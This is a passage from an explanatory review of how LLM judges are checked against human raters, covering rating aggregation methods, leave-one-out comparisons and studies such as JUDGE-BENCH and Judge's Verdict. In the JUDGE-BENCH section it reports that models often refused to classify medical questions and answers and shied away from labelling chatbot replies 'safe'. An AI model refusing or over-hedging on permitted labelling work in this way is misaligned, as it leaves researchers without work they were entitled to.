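**Strict consensus** accepts a label only when all raters agree. It leaves three of the four answers unlabeled, and the remaining one is likely to be easy. Dobrowolska and colleagues, who studied AI systems that repair descriptions of biological processes, used a version that keeps every item. They counted an error only if both human raters, working blind, flagged it, so disagreement counts as "no error". A judge that finds a real error that one rater missed is therefore scored as wrong.

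**Adjudication** gives the decision to a senior rater. The senior ratings in the table are made up for the example, because they can't be calculated from the votes. On answer 4, the senior rater sides with the one person who noticed a serious mistake, which no voting rule would do. The label then depends on the senior rater's judgement alone. Senior raters also often see only the disputed items, so they can't correct a mistake that all the other raters made.

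*BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for work on legal briefs, had a senior reviewer grade the scores given by legal experts and an LLM judge. The reviewer, an author of the paper with a relevant background, graded each score from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (fully fair). The judge's scores received an average grade of 4.6 for summaries of arguments and 4.9 for completions of arguments. The individual experts' average grades ranged from 2.4 to 4.2 for summaries and from 3.1 to 4.3 for completions. If the reviewer was right, the majority opinion of these experts would have been a poor reference for evaluating the judge. But the result rests on the opinion of one person, who also had a stake in the benchmark.

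The **Dawid-Skene model** gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 as a way to recover patients' true answers from conflicting records. The model assumes that each item has one true label and that each rater has fixed error rates, such as a 30% chance of scoring a right answer as partly right. If rater m gives the rating rₘ, the probability that the true label is k is:

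P(k | all ratings) ∝ P(k) × P(r₁ | k) × P(r₂ | k) × … × P(rₘ | k)

Here P(k) is how common label k is, and P(rₘ | k) is how often rater m gives that rating to items whose true label is k. Nobody knows the true labels or the error rates at first, so a computer estimates them in turns. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for viewers' boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, describes the procedure:

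1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from the ratings.
2. Use these labels to calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is over.

Suppose the five people have also rated several hundred other answers, and the model estimates that A is right 95% of the time, B 90%, and C, D and E 60% each. Assume that the three scores are equally common and that a rater who errs is equally likely to pick either wrong score. For answer 2, the product is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20³ = 0.00684 if the true score is 2. It is 0.025 × 0.05 × 0.60³ = 0.00027 if the true score is 1, and much smaller if it is 0. The model therefore gives a score of 2 a 96% probability, even though C, D and E all chose 1.

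*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the Dawid-Skene model with majority voting. If most raters answer carelessly, Dawid-Skene can identify the few good ones, who would be outvoted in a majority vote. If the items are of two types and some raters understand only one type, Dawid-Skene does worse, because it also relies on these raters for the items they don't understand. The model also needs a lot of data. With five categories, it must estimate 20 error rates for each rater, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that the number of ratings it needs grows with the square of the number of categories. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd* uses majority voting partly because earlier studies had found that it beats more complex models for groups of 10 to 20 fairly good raters.

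A more basic weakness is that the model has no true labels to check against, so it can estimate raters' accuracy only from how well they agree with one another. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) compares this to "a popularity contest for labels". The key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that raters' errors are independent once we know the true label. If C, D and E all copied their ratings from the same chatbot, they would agree with each other constantly, and the model would probably treat them as the most accurate raters and give A and B less weight.

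Combining ratings changes the judge's score, whichever method researchers use. Nakamura and colleagues compared LLM labels of political texts with the labels of three individual coders and with the coders' majority label. Alpha was 0.08 higher on average with the majority label, even though the texts and the LLM labels were the same. A study that uses majority labels will therefore tend to report higher agreement than one that uses individual ratings, even if the judges are equally good.

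### The results of Judge's Verdict

Han and colleagues compared 43 open models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and 11 closed models with both the average human score and three individual raters. The first test required a correlation of at least 0.80 with that average. The second used a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a judge's average kappa with the three raters was above or below the human figure. The researchers called judges with z-scores between −1 and 1 "human-like" and those above 1 "super-consistent".

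| Judge | Correlation | Kappa | z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.846 | 0.780 | −0.04 | Human-like |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 | −0.44 | Human-like |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Failed second test |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.809 | 0.720 | −1.85 | Failed second test |
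| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.800 | 0.730 | −2.73 | Failed second test |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.020 | 0.005 | −54.74 | Failed both tests |

Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent. Han and colleagues suggest that the super-consistent judges may identify the correct score more reliably than one person does, or may ignore subtleties that lead people to disagree, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

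The z-scores are hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, the human average and standard deviation come only from the three pairs of people, so they should be the same for every judge. But Llama 3.1 8B has a slightly higher kappa than GPT-4o and a much worse z-score. The paper says that the human average varies with the judge in the group, which may explain this, but it would mean that judges were held to different standards. Qwen3 30B had a z-score of almost exactly zero with a kappa of 0.780, so the human average it was compared with was below the headline figure of 0.801 for human agreement. Only five of the 54 judges had a kappa above 0.801. A cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations would have let six more judges pass, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat.

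Mixtral 8x22B, which came first, was also one of the four models that wrote the answers. The reference answers may have limited any favouritism towards its own answers, but the paper doesn't test for this. The public release has human ratings for only 200 of the 1,994 answers, so outsiders can check only part of the work. The safest conclusion is that many models available in 2025 could compare an answer with a known correct one about as consistently as trained people. It doesn't follow that they could judge open-ended answers equally well.

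### JUDGE-BENCH and the reuse of older ratings

Reusing human ratings lets researchers cover many more tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH from 20 existing datasets with over 70,000 items. People had rated, among other things, the grammar of sentences, the quality of translations and summaries, the logic of arguments, and the safety of chatbot replies. The team converted the datasets to one format and kept individual ratings wherever the original researchers had published them.

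They then tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. Where the original instructions for the human raters were available, they used those as the prompt and added an instruction to choose one of the permitted answers without explaining it. For the other datasets, they wrote a prompt based on the description in the original paper. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably improve agreement. In smaller tests, neither did adding examples or rewording the prompt.

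The table shows some of the results for the six models that nearly always gave a valid answer. The measure is kappa for categories and Spearman's rank correlation for scores.

| What people rated | Measure | GPT-4o | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.84 |
| The same, with wrong answers designed to fool judges | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.58 |
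| Whether a summary fits the facts in its source | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.24 to −0.09 |
| Reasoning on school mathematics problems | Correlation | 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Quality of news summaries (SummEval) | Correlation | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.54 |
| English–German translation, 2020 data | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.20 to 0.63 |
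| English–German translation, 2023 data | Correlation | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.23 |

These models are now old, so we can learn little from the figures about what the best current judges can do. The differences between tasks are more useful. GPT-4o agreed closely with people about mathematical reasoning and hardly at all about some translations. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.63 on one dataset and 0.22 on another for the same pair of languages. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on another, and Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human ratings for each new task.

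Some of the low scores come from how the researchers built the comparison. The models often refused to classify medical questions and answers, and GPT-4o gave a valid response only 35% of the time. The researchers replaced every invalid response with a random label, so GPT-4o's kappa of 0.01 on this dataset partly reflects its refusals. On the DICES data, the models avoided the label "safe" and preferred "unsafe" or "unsure", which suggests they were more cautious than the human raters.

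JUDGE-BENCH also estimates an "upper bound" for each dataset with several ratings per item. It repeatedly draws one person's rating for each item and compares these ratings with everyone's combined rating. As in the MT-Bench study, the combined rating apparently includes the person's own, which raises the correlation a great deal when there are only three raters. Even if all three scored at random, each would have a correlation of about 0.58 (1/√3) with their average. On Topical Chat, a set of conversations, the upper bound was 0.56, although agreement among the human raters (alpha) was only 0.08. On the NewsRoom summaries, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.59 was just under the bound of 0.62, but the human raters' alpha was only 0.11, so GPT-4o may have tracked the average much better than a typical person did.

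### Choosing between human and LLM ratings

Some datasets contain both human and LLM ratings so that developers can choose between them for each item. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) created MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers with preferences from people and from a language model. They wanted to train reward models, which learn from such preferences to score new answers. Because human preferences are expensive, they asked which pairs most needed them.

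The team trained another model to predict how well a reward model would perform with a given mixture of human and LLM labels, then used its predictions to select a mixture. Reward models trained on the selected mixture scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on only one kind of label. Human labels helped most with prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This is good evidence that routing can improve a reward model, but it doesn't show that the chosen labels are closer to a human consensus.

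### When human ratings depend on a model

All of these comparisons assume that the human ratings come from humans. If some raters copy a chatbot's answers, a judge based on the same model will seem to agree with people more than it does. For example, if a judge agrees with unaided raters on 65% of items and 30% of the raters copy its answers, measured agreement rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65, or about 76%.

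Some crowd workers use chatbots for writing. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used one to summarise research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about a third did on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in mid-2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting looked suspicious, which came to 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. These are estimates from small samples, and nobody knows which answers came from a chatbot. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been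 working together. When the researchers asked a separate group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well, since 29% of the participants then gave low-quality answers such as "yes" to open questions.

These studies detected chatbot use in written answers, but most ratings need only a click. Xu and Malkin found that 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Three leading chatbots answered the same question correctly, so many of the suspected users had probably clicked an option themselves without reading carefully. Ratings from such people would add noise, which would lower agreement between LLM judges and humans rather than raise it. Chatbot use among raters could therefore either raise or lower that agreement.

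The evidence is much clearer for raters who see a model's suggestion before they decide. Researchers often use this setup because checking labels seems faster than creating them. Schroeder and colleagues tested it in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers, mainly on 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote with any of 20 themes that applied, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, while others worked without suggestions.

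Among people who hadn't seen GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels it had suggested. This rose to 81–87% among those who had seen them, depending on how the interface presented the suggestions. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its text suggestions. The suggestions didn't save any time, and they changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers, because the number of quotes labelled as "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

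Some of the extra labels may have been correct. People can easily overlook one of 20 themes, and *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their speakers, found that a model sometimes identified clues that human raters missed. But labels produced this way can't be used to measure the model's accuracy, because nobody can tell which ones the raters would have chosen without its help.

Suggestions can also mislead people when there is a correct answer to find. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag the error. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical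 of AI caught more errors, so reference labels made this way depend partly on who checks them.

A small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) points the other way. Two people checked a model's emotion labels for 40 texts. When they later worked without seeing the labels, their agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels. The test is too small to outweigh the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, especially since both people had already practised with the model's answers.

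As a safeguard, raters in *WhoSaidIt* recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's output, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. Researchers can use the first set of ratings to evaluate the model and the second to correct oversights, if they keep the two sets separate.

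## Why can a judge agree with the majority more often than people agree with each other?

A judge can match a majority label more often than two people match each other, even if the judge is no better than either of them. A majority vote removes many of the mistakes in individual ratings, so it is easier to match than one person's rating.

### Three people and one judge

Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question about each item. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

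Two of these people agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), so they agree on 58% of items. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), so it is right on 78.4%.

A judge that is also right 70% of the time and makes independent mistakes matches the majority when both are right (0.7 × 0.784 = 54.9%) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.216 = 6.5%), a total of 61.4%. Compared with the 58% agreement between two people, this would make the judge seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other, although all four raters are equally accurate.

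A perfect judge would match the majority only when the majority is right, which is 78.4% of the time. The study would count the other 21.6% as the judge's errors.

People match the majority even more often than the perfect judge does if the majority includes their own vote, as it probably did in the MT-Bench study. All three people give the same answer on 37% of items (0.7³ + 0.3³), so all three match the majority. On the other 63%, the vote is 2–1, so two of the three match it. On average, a person matches the majority on 37% + ⅔ × 63% = 79% of items.

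Larger panels change all of these figures except the 58% agreement between two people.

| People in the panel | Majority is right (also a perfect judge's score) | Score of a judge as good as one person | Score of a person whose own vote counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% | 79.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% | 74.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 66.0% | 71.8% |

As the panel grows, the last two columns both approach 70%, the raters' true accuracy. Adding people therefore reduces the problem of the person's own vote, but it widens the gap between the judge's score and the 58% agreement between two people.

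### Fair comparisons

The simplest fair comparison is to score both the judge and the person against single raters. In the example, a person and an equally good judge would then each score 58%, and a perfect judge would score 70%.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour by AI models, used this method. Six people worked in pairs, and each pair checked the same 30 replies for violations of a rubric. The LLM judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and partners agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The sample is small, but the two figures are comparable and place the judge close to the level of another person.

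The alternative is a leave-one-out comparison. With four people, researchers compare each person with the majority of the other three and average the results. They then compare the judge with the majority of each of the same groups of three. An equally good judge and person both score 61.4%, and a perfect judge scores 78.4%. If the raters' mistakes are independent, this method makes an unusually good judge easier to recognise, because a perfect judge leads by 17 points, compared with 12 points with single raters.

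The judge and the person must be scored against groups of the same size. With only three people, leaving one out leaves two, who disagree on 42% of items. If a coin toss settles these ties, the two-person label is right only 70% of the time and the person's score falls back to 58%. A judge scored against all three people would still get 61.4%. He and colleagues had this problem with code summaries that had three ratings each. Leaving one rater out gave almost the same human baseline as comparing pairs, and they advise using at least four raters.

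Some recent papers still measure judges and experts against different targets. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with labels combined from five experts, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. For ratings of validity, the judge's kappa was 0.82 and the kappas for pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, which the paper describes as comparable. But if five experts were each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no items, two of them would agree on 82% of items, while an equally good judge would match their majority on 89%. A judge as good as a typical expert should therefore score above a typical pair. This one only equalled the lowest pair, so it was probably further from the consensus on validity than most of the experts.

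### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known result about the accuracy of majorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form, which concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If votes are independent and all voters have the same chance of being right, above one half, then a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, with the probability approaching 1. The rising figures in the table, from 78.4% to 90.1%, are an example.

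Independence requires more than raters not speaking to each other. They can still make the same mistakes because they read the same item and instructions and often share a language and background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences common causes and notes that they usually make voters more likely to be right or wrong together.

Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's model rarely fits a courtroom. The model requires that only the defendant's guilt or innocence link the jurors' votes, but jurors all see the same evidence, and misleading evidence can mislead all of them. Similarly, raters all read the same item. Adding more raters shows more precisely how people interpret it, but if its wording misleads most readers, the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong.

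### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose each person is still right 70% of the time, but everyone gets the same 20 of every 100 items wrong. On the other 80, each person is right 87.5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three people is then wrong on all of the first 20 and right on 95.7% of the other 80.

| Rater | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority of three other people |
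|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 76.6% |
| Judge that falls for the same traps | 70% | 87.4% |
| Person left out of the majority | 70% | 87.4% |

The perfect judge now scores almost 11 points below an ordinary person, and even below the 82.5% agreement between two people. The leave-one-out comparison is still fair, but it measures how close each rater comes to the consensus, which is often wrong here. Adding more people would not solve the problem, because with a very large panel the perfect judge would score 80% and the judge that shares the crowd's mistakes would score 90%.

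*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) looked for such cases by reviewing model answers that the original human labels had marked as wrong. The human label was wrong in 10 of 35 cases for OpenAI's o3-mini and in 13 of 31 for GPT-4o. However, correcting only these labels would overstate the models' accuracy. The paper notes that nobody reviewed the answers on which models and people agreed, and some of those may also have been wrong.

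A majority can also outvote a person who noticed something important. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, identified 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but that the majority labelled "not sexist". One annotator had labelled 14 of them sexist. A model that agreed with this annotator would be marked wrong on all 14 if it were scored against the majority label.

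The same study found that models disagreed with the majority on 30–45% of contested comments, compared with one in three for a randomly chosen annotator. The annotator figure is one in three by definition, because one of three people always disagrees with a 2–1 majority. The majority also includes the annotator's own vote, which makes annotators look better than if each were compared only with the other two.

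### What agreement can prove about accuracy

Under some conditions, agreement figures can show that a model is more accurate than people even when nobody knows the correct answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) proved two results about this in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*.

The first limits how accurate people can be. If two people are each right with probability p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right on at least p² of items. They agree on all of these, so p can't exceed the square root of their agreement. Agreement of 58% means that people are right at most 76% of the time. (Their true accuracy in the first example was 70%.)

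The second result is that a model's agreement with a reference label can't exceed its true accuracy if, when the reference is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. Under that condition, a model whose agreement with the majority is above the upper limit for people must be more accurate than the average person.

To pass this test in the first example, a judge would have to be right more than 96% of the time. The test also depends on the condition about mistakes, which fails in the example with traps. A judge with a true accuracy of 70% agrees with the majority on 87.4% of items there, so its agreement is no longer a lower limit on its accuracy.

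Xu and colleagues' assumptions held when they checked them on pictures in which people had to find the most common colour or shape. They then applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, five people had decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. SemBERT, a model from 2020, matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time, above a strict upper limit of 90.4% for the average person. Xu and colleagues conclude that SemBERT was very probably better than the average annotator, but assumptions that hold for pictures may not hold for sentences. SemBERT had learned the task from other SNLI labels, so it could have picked up the annotators' shared mistakes. Xu and colleagues sensibly recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of labels known to be correct.

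### Splitting items by human agreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Beyond Correlation* that an overall agreement score can hide a judge's weaknesses. They reanalysed SNLI and the similar MNLI collection, each with about 10,000 items and five human labels per item. They also used 1,600 summaries from SummEval, each with three expert ratings, and the MT-Bench comparisons that at least three people had judged. The LLM judges included GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

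The researchers grouped the items by how many people had chosen the most common label. For SNLI and MNLI, they asked each judge for 20 answers per item and used its most frequent answer. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Sonnet on one of MNLI's two parts. The results for the other part were nearly the same.

| How the five people voted | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between human and judge majorities |
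|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems to agree with the majority slightly better than people agree with each other. But its lead comes entirely from the disputed items. On the unanimous ones, it agrees with the majority less than people agree with each other. SummEval showed the same pattern. For coherence, Mistral's alpha with the median rating was 0.35 on unanimous summaries, where the experts' alpha was 1.00. On the most disputed summaries, Mistral's alpha was 0.55 and the experts' was 0.19. The MT-Bench results are much weaker evidence because the main analysis covers only 36 to 52 comparisons for each pair of models.

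Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the judge's ability to reproduce the human majority is largely an illusion created by noisy labels. They simulated two people and a third rater that chose labels at random. When the two people disagreed on most items, the random rater seemed to agree with them more than they agreed with each other. As the two people agreed on more items, the random rater came to agree with them less than they agreed with each other.

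If two people give an item different yes-or-no labels, any third answer must match one of them. A random rater agrees with each person half the time, which is more often than they agree with each other if they disagree on more than half of the items. The two people would then agree less often than chance predicts, which can easily happen in a group of items that researchers selected for disagreement but would be very unusual in a whole dataset. The simulation is a good warning about disputed items, but it doesn't suggest that a random judge would have reached an overall alpha of 0.72 on MNLI.

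### Arithmetic or a weakness of the judge?

Much of the pattern in the MNLI table would appear even if the judge were another person. In the first example, where three people and a judge are each right 70% of the time, two people agree on 100% of the unanimous items and 33% of the split ones. The judge matches the majority on 67% of the unanimous items and 58% of the split ones. It therefore seems worse than people on unanimous items and better on split ones, although it is just as accurate as they are.

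The human alpha of 1.00 on unanimous items is also true by definition, because the researchers selected these items for perfect agreement. A new person would not always agree with the original five. The published MNLI figures allow a rough leave-one-out estimate. All five people agreed on 58% of items, so any of them would match the other four. On another 25%, one person dissented. Leaving out one rater at random removes the dissenter a fifth of the time, so in another 5% of cases the remaining four agree and the person left out disagrees with them. A person therefore matches four unanimous raters in about 58 out of 63 cases, or 92%. By the same method, Claude 3 Sonnet matches them in about 88%.

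So on MNLI, the judge's real shortfall on clear items was only about four percentage points. On SNLI it was larger, as a person scored about 91% and the judge 80%. The arithmetic explains why people score perfectly on unanimous items and very low on disputed ones, but it can't be used to predict how often a judge will contradict a clear human consensus, which depends on the model and the prompt. The models in this study are now old, and the researchers mostly reused prompts written for GPT-4 without adapting them to each judge.

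He and colleagues ran a similar analysis on software-engineering ratings and included three recent models: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. On code summaries that all three human raters had scored alike for content, the new models had an alpha of 0.52 to 0.68 with the human score. The older GPT-4-turbo had 0.63 for summaries of Java code and 0.68 for Python. On the most disputed Python summaries, the new models had 0.27 to 0.40, while alpha among the human raters was slightly below zero. So the pattern Elangovan and colleagues described persists with much stronger models, at least on this task.

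To test whether the lead on disputed summaries was meaningful, the researchers scored a human rater in the same way. They left out one of the three raters, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the omitted rater as the judge. That rater beat the human baseline by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30. Since a person had a larger lead than the model, a lead on items selected for disagreement is not evidence of superhuman judgement.

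A set of commit messages with six human ratings each allowed a better leave-one-out comparison. On the half of the messages where people disagreed most about how well the message explained the reason for a change, GPT-4's alpha with the median rating was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the people. The fair baseline is one person's alpha with the median of the other five, which was 0.57, and the difference between GPT-4 and this baseline was not statistically significant. The three newer models scored between 0.50 and 0.56, which is above the alpha among the people but below the fair baseline.

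Clear messages, on which five people agreed, are a better test of whether judges have a real weakness. The researchers compared both the sixth person and GPT-4 with those five. The sixth person's alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for how well the message described the change and to 0.76 for how well it explained the reason. GPT-4 was still significantly worse on both. For code readability, the same check reduced the shortfall of the judge, Mistral Large, from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

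The researchers did not run this last check on the newer models. Over all the commit messages, those models scored 0.45 to 0.54 for describing the change and 0.60 to 0.64 for explaining the reason, while people scored 0.65 and 0.78 in the leave-one-out comparison. These gaps don't come from selecting clear or disputed items. The prompts may explain part of them, because the researchers reused prompts that earlier studies had used for older models.

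## How well do LLM judges match ordinary raters and trained coders?

Recent LLM judges agree with careful human raters about as often as those raters agree with each other, and usually more often than crowd workers do. The best evidence comes from studies in which people and models label the same items using the same written instructions. But a judge that matches people on average may still do much worse than they do on a particular criterion.

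### Two early results

In 2023, the developers of *AlpacaEval*, an automatic benchmark for chatbots, compared GPT-4 with human raters on about 650 instructions, using a leave-one-out method. For each instruction, four crowd workers had chosen the better of two answers.

GPT-4 matched the majority of three people 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single worker. These scores look low partly because the majority was sometimes wrong. If the workers' errors were independent and all the pairs were equally hard, even a perfect judge would have matched the majority only about 83% of the time. On the same assumptions, a worker picked the better answer about 74% of the time and GPT-4 about 79%.

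GPT-4 therefore matched the majority slightly more often than one crowd worker did. The crude rule of always choosing the longer answer came close to both, at 62.2%. GPT-4's lead depended on its prompt. With a prompt from LMSYS, the group behind MT-Bench, it scored 65.3%, just below a single worker.

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, reported a much larger lead over crowd workers. ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The study used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most about how social media platforms moderate content. The tasks included judging a text's relevance, topic and framing of the issue. Trained political science students, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and ChatGPT all used the same instructions.

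"Accuracy" here means agreement with the students on texts that two students had labeled the same way. The students have no accuracy score of their own, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT was as good as another trained student. On the relevance tasks, which have only two possible answers, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83%, so a trained coder could do much better.

The paper also reports higher "intercoder agreement" for ChatGPT (91–97%) than for the students (79%) or the crowd workers (56%). But the ChatGPT figure compares two runs of the same model, while the others compare two different people. The ChatGPT figure therefore shows that the model was repeatable, which is a much weaker property than agreement between different coders.

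### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each LLM with individual people, and those people with each other. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each task. Thirteen LLMs and three doctoral students independently labelled the texts, using one codebook of written labelling rules per task. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

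The students agreed much more on some tasks than on others. Their alpha was 0.87 for whether a campaign message attacked an opponent, but −0.02 for whether a parliamentary speech used emotive rhetoric. One reason for the low agreement is that politicians often thank and praise each other out of courtesy, and the codebook didn't specify whether this counts as emotive. The table separates the seven tasks with a human alpha above 0.4 from the seven with a lower one.

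| Measure | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between an LLM and the people (all models except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| LLM's agreement with one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| LLM's agreement with one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Chance that two LLM labels differ when all three people agree | 8% | 9% |
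| Chance that two LLM labels differ when the people are split | 25% | 24% |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The models agreed less with people when people agreed less with each other.

The middle rows show that LLMs and people tend to find the same texts difficult. The researchers set one student aside, used the other two to decide whether a text was clear or disputed, and then compared the LLM with the first. That student's judgments didn't affect which texts counted as disputed, so the method itself doesn't cause the fall in agreement from 89% on clear texts to 66% on disputed ones. If people's disagreements were only random mistakes spread evenly over the texts, a dispute between two people would tell us little about how often an LLM agrees with a third.

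Expert knowledge didn't remove the ambiguity in these texts, at least in one small sample. Five political scientists who work on the relevant subjects labelled 20 texts each for two of the tasks. They agreed with each other on 93% of the texts that the models labelled most consistently, and on 60% of those that divided the models most.

Crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students less than the LLMs did. The researchers recruited 165 people in the United States and gave each of them 20 texts from one task. Half were texts the LLMs had disagreed on least, and half were texts they had disagreed on most. On these texts, the average alpha with the students was 0.33 for an LLM and 0.20 for a crowd worker. The LLMs agreed more with the students than the crowd workers did on 11 of the 14 tasks.

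Ambiguity can't explain all of the crowd's disagreement. In the two tasks that the specialists also labelled, crowd workers agreed with each other on only 60% of the easy texts, compared with 93% for both the specialists and the students. Many workers probably weren't reading carefully. Political knowledge, education and interest in the news didn't reliably predict which workers did better.

The comparison somewhat understates how well crowds perform, because it scores workers one at a time and researchers usually combine several workers' labels. The gap may also differ in ordinary samples, since the researchers chose the texts by how much the models agreed on them. Still, these results fit those of Gilardi and colleagues and suggest that an LLM is often a better choice than a single crowd worker for this kind of labelling.

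### What a clearer codebook changes

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether clearer rules reduce disagreement, using texts in which US officials advised their leaders during Cold War crises. The three students and the LLMs had to decide whether each text discussed the adversary's domestic politics. With the first codebook, the students reached an alpha of about 0.27. The researchers then added clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the students rose to 0.64 on the same texts, and several LLMs reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the students. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

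The students wrote the paper, developed the new codebook and had already labelled the same texts once, so some of their improvement may not have come from the written rules. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test, because different people used each version. Alpha among them rose from 0.05 to 0.36. Their agreement with the students rose only from 60% to 66%, which is not a statistically significant increase with 20 texts and about a dozen workers per version.

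The researchers also tried 64 versions of the prompt on seven open models. Adding explicit classification rules raised agreement with people by about three percentage points. Giving the model a role or asking it to reason step by step had less effect.

A codebook that produces more agreement doesn't always measure the concept better. A rule to answer "yes" whenever a certain word appears would produce nearly perfect agreement, but it would miss every text that expresses the idea in other words. Nakamura and colleagues make this point themselves and recommend leaving some texts unresolved rather than forcing them into a category.

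The researchers reconstructed most of the study's codebooks from descriptions in the original articles, with help from GPT-5.5. Instructions that an LLM helped write might suit LLMs better than people. To check, they repeated the comparison on three other datasets with expert-written codebooks.

The best models again did about as well as people. On a test of whether sentences were nostalgic, the original coders' average alpha with one another was 0.56, and GPT-5.5's alpha with them was 0.54. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, which had 12 categories, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original labels better (0.64 and 0.67) than the three doctoral students did (0.46). Weaker models sometimes did worse than people.

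### Does equal agreement mean equal quality?

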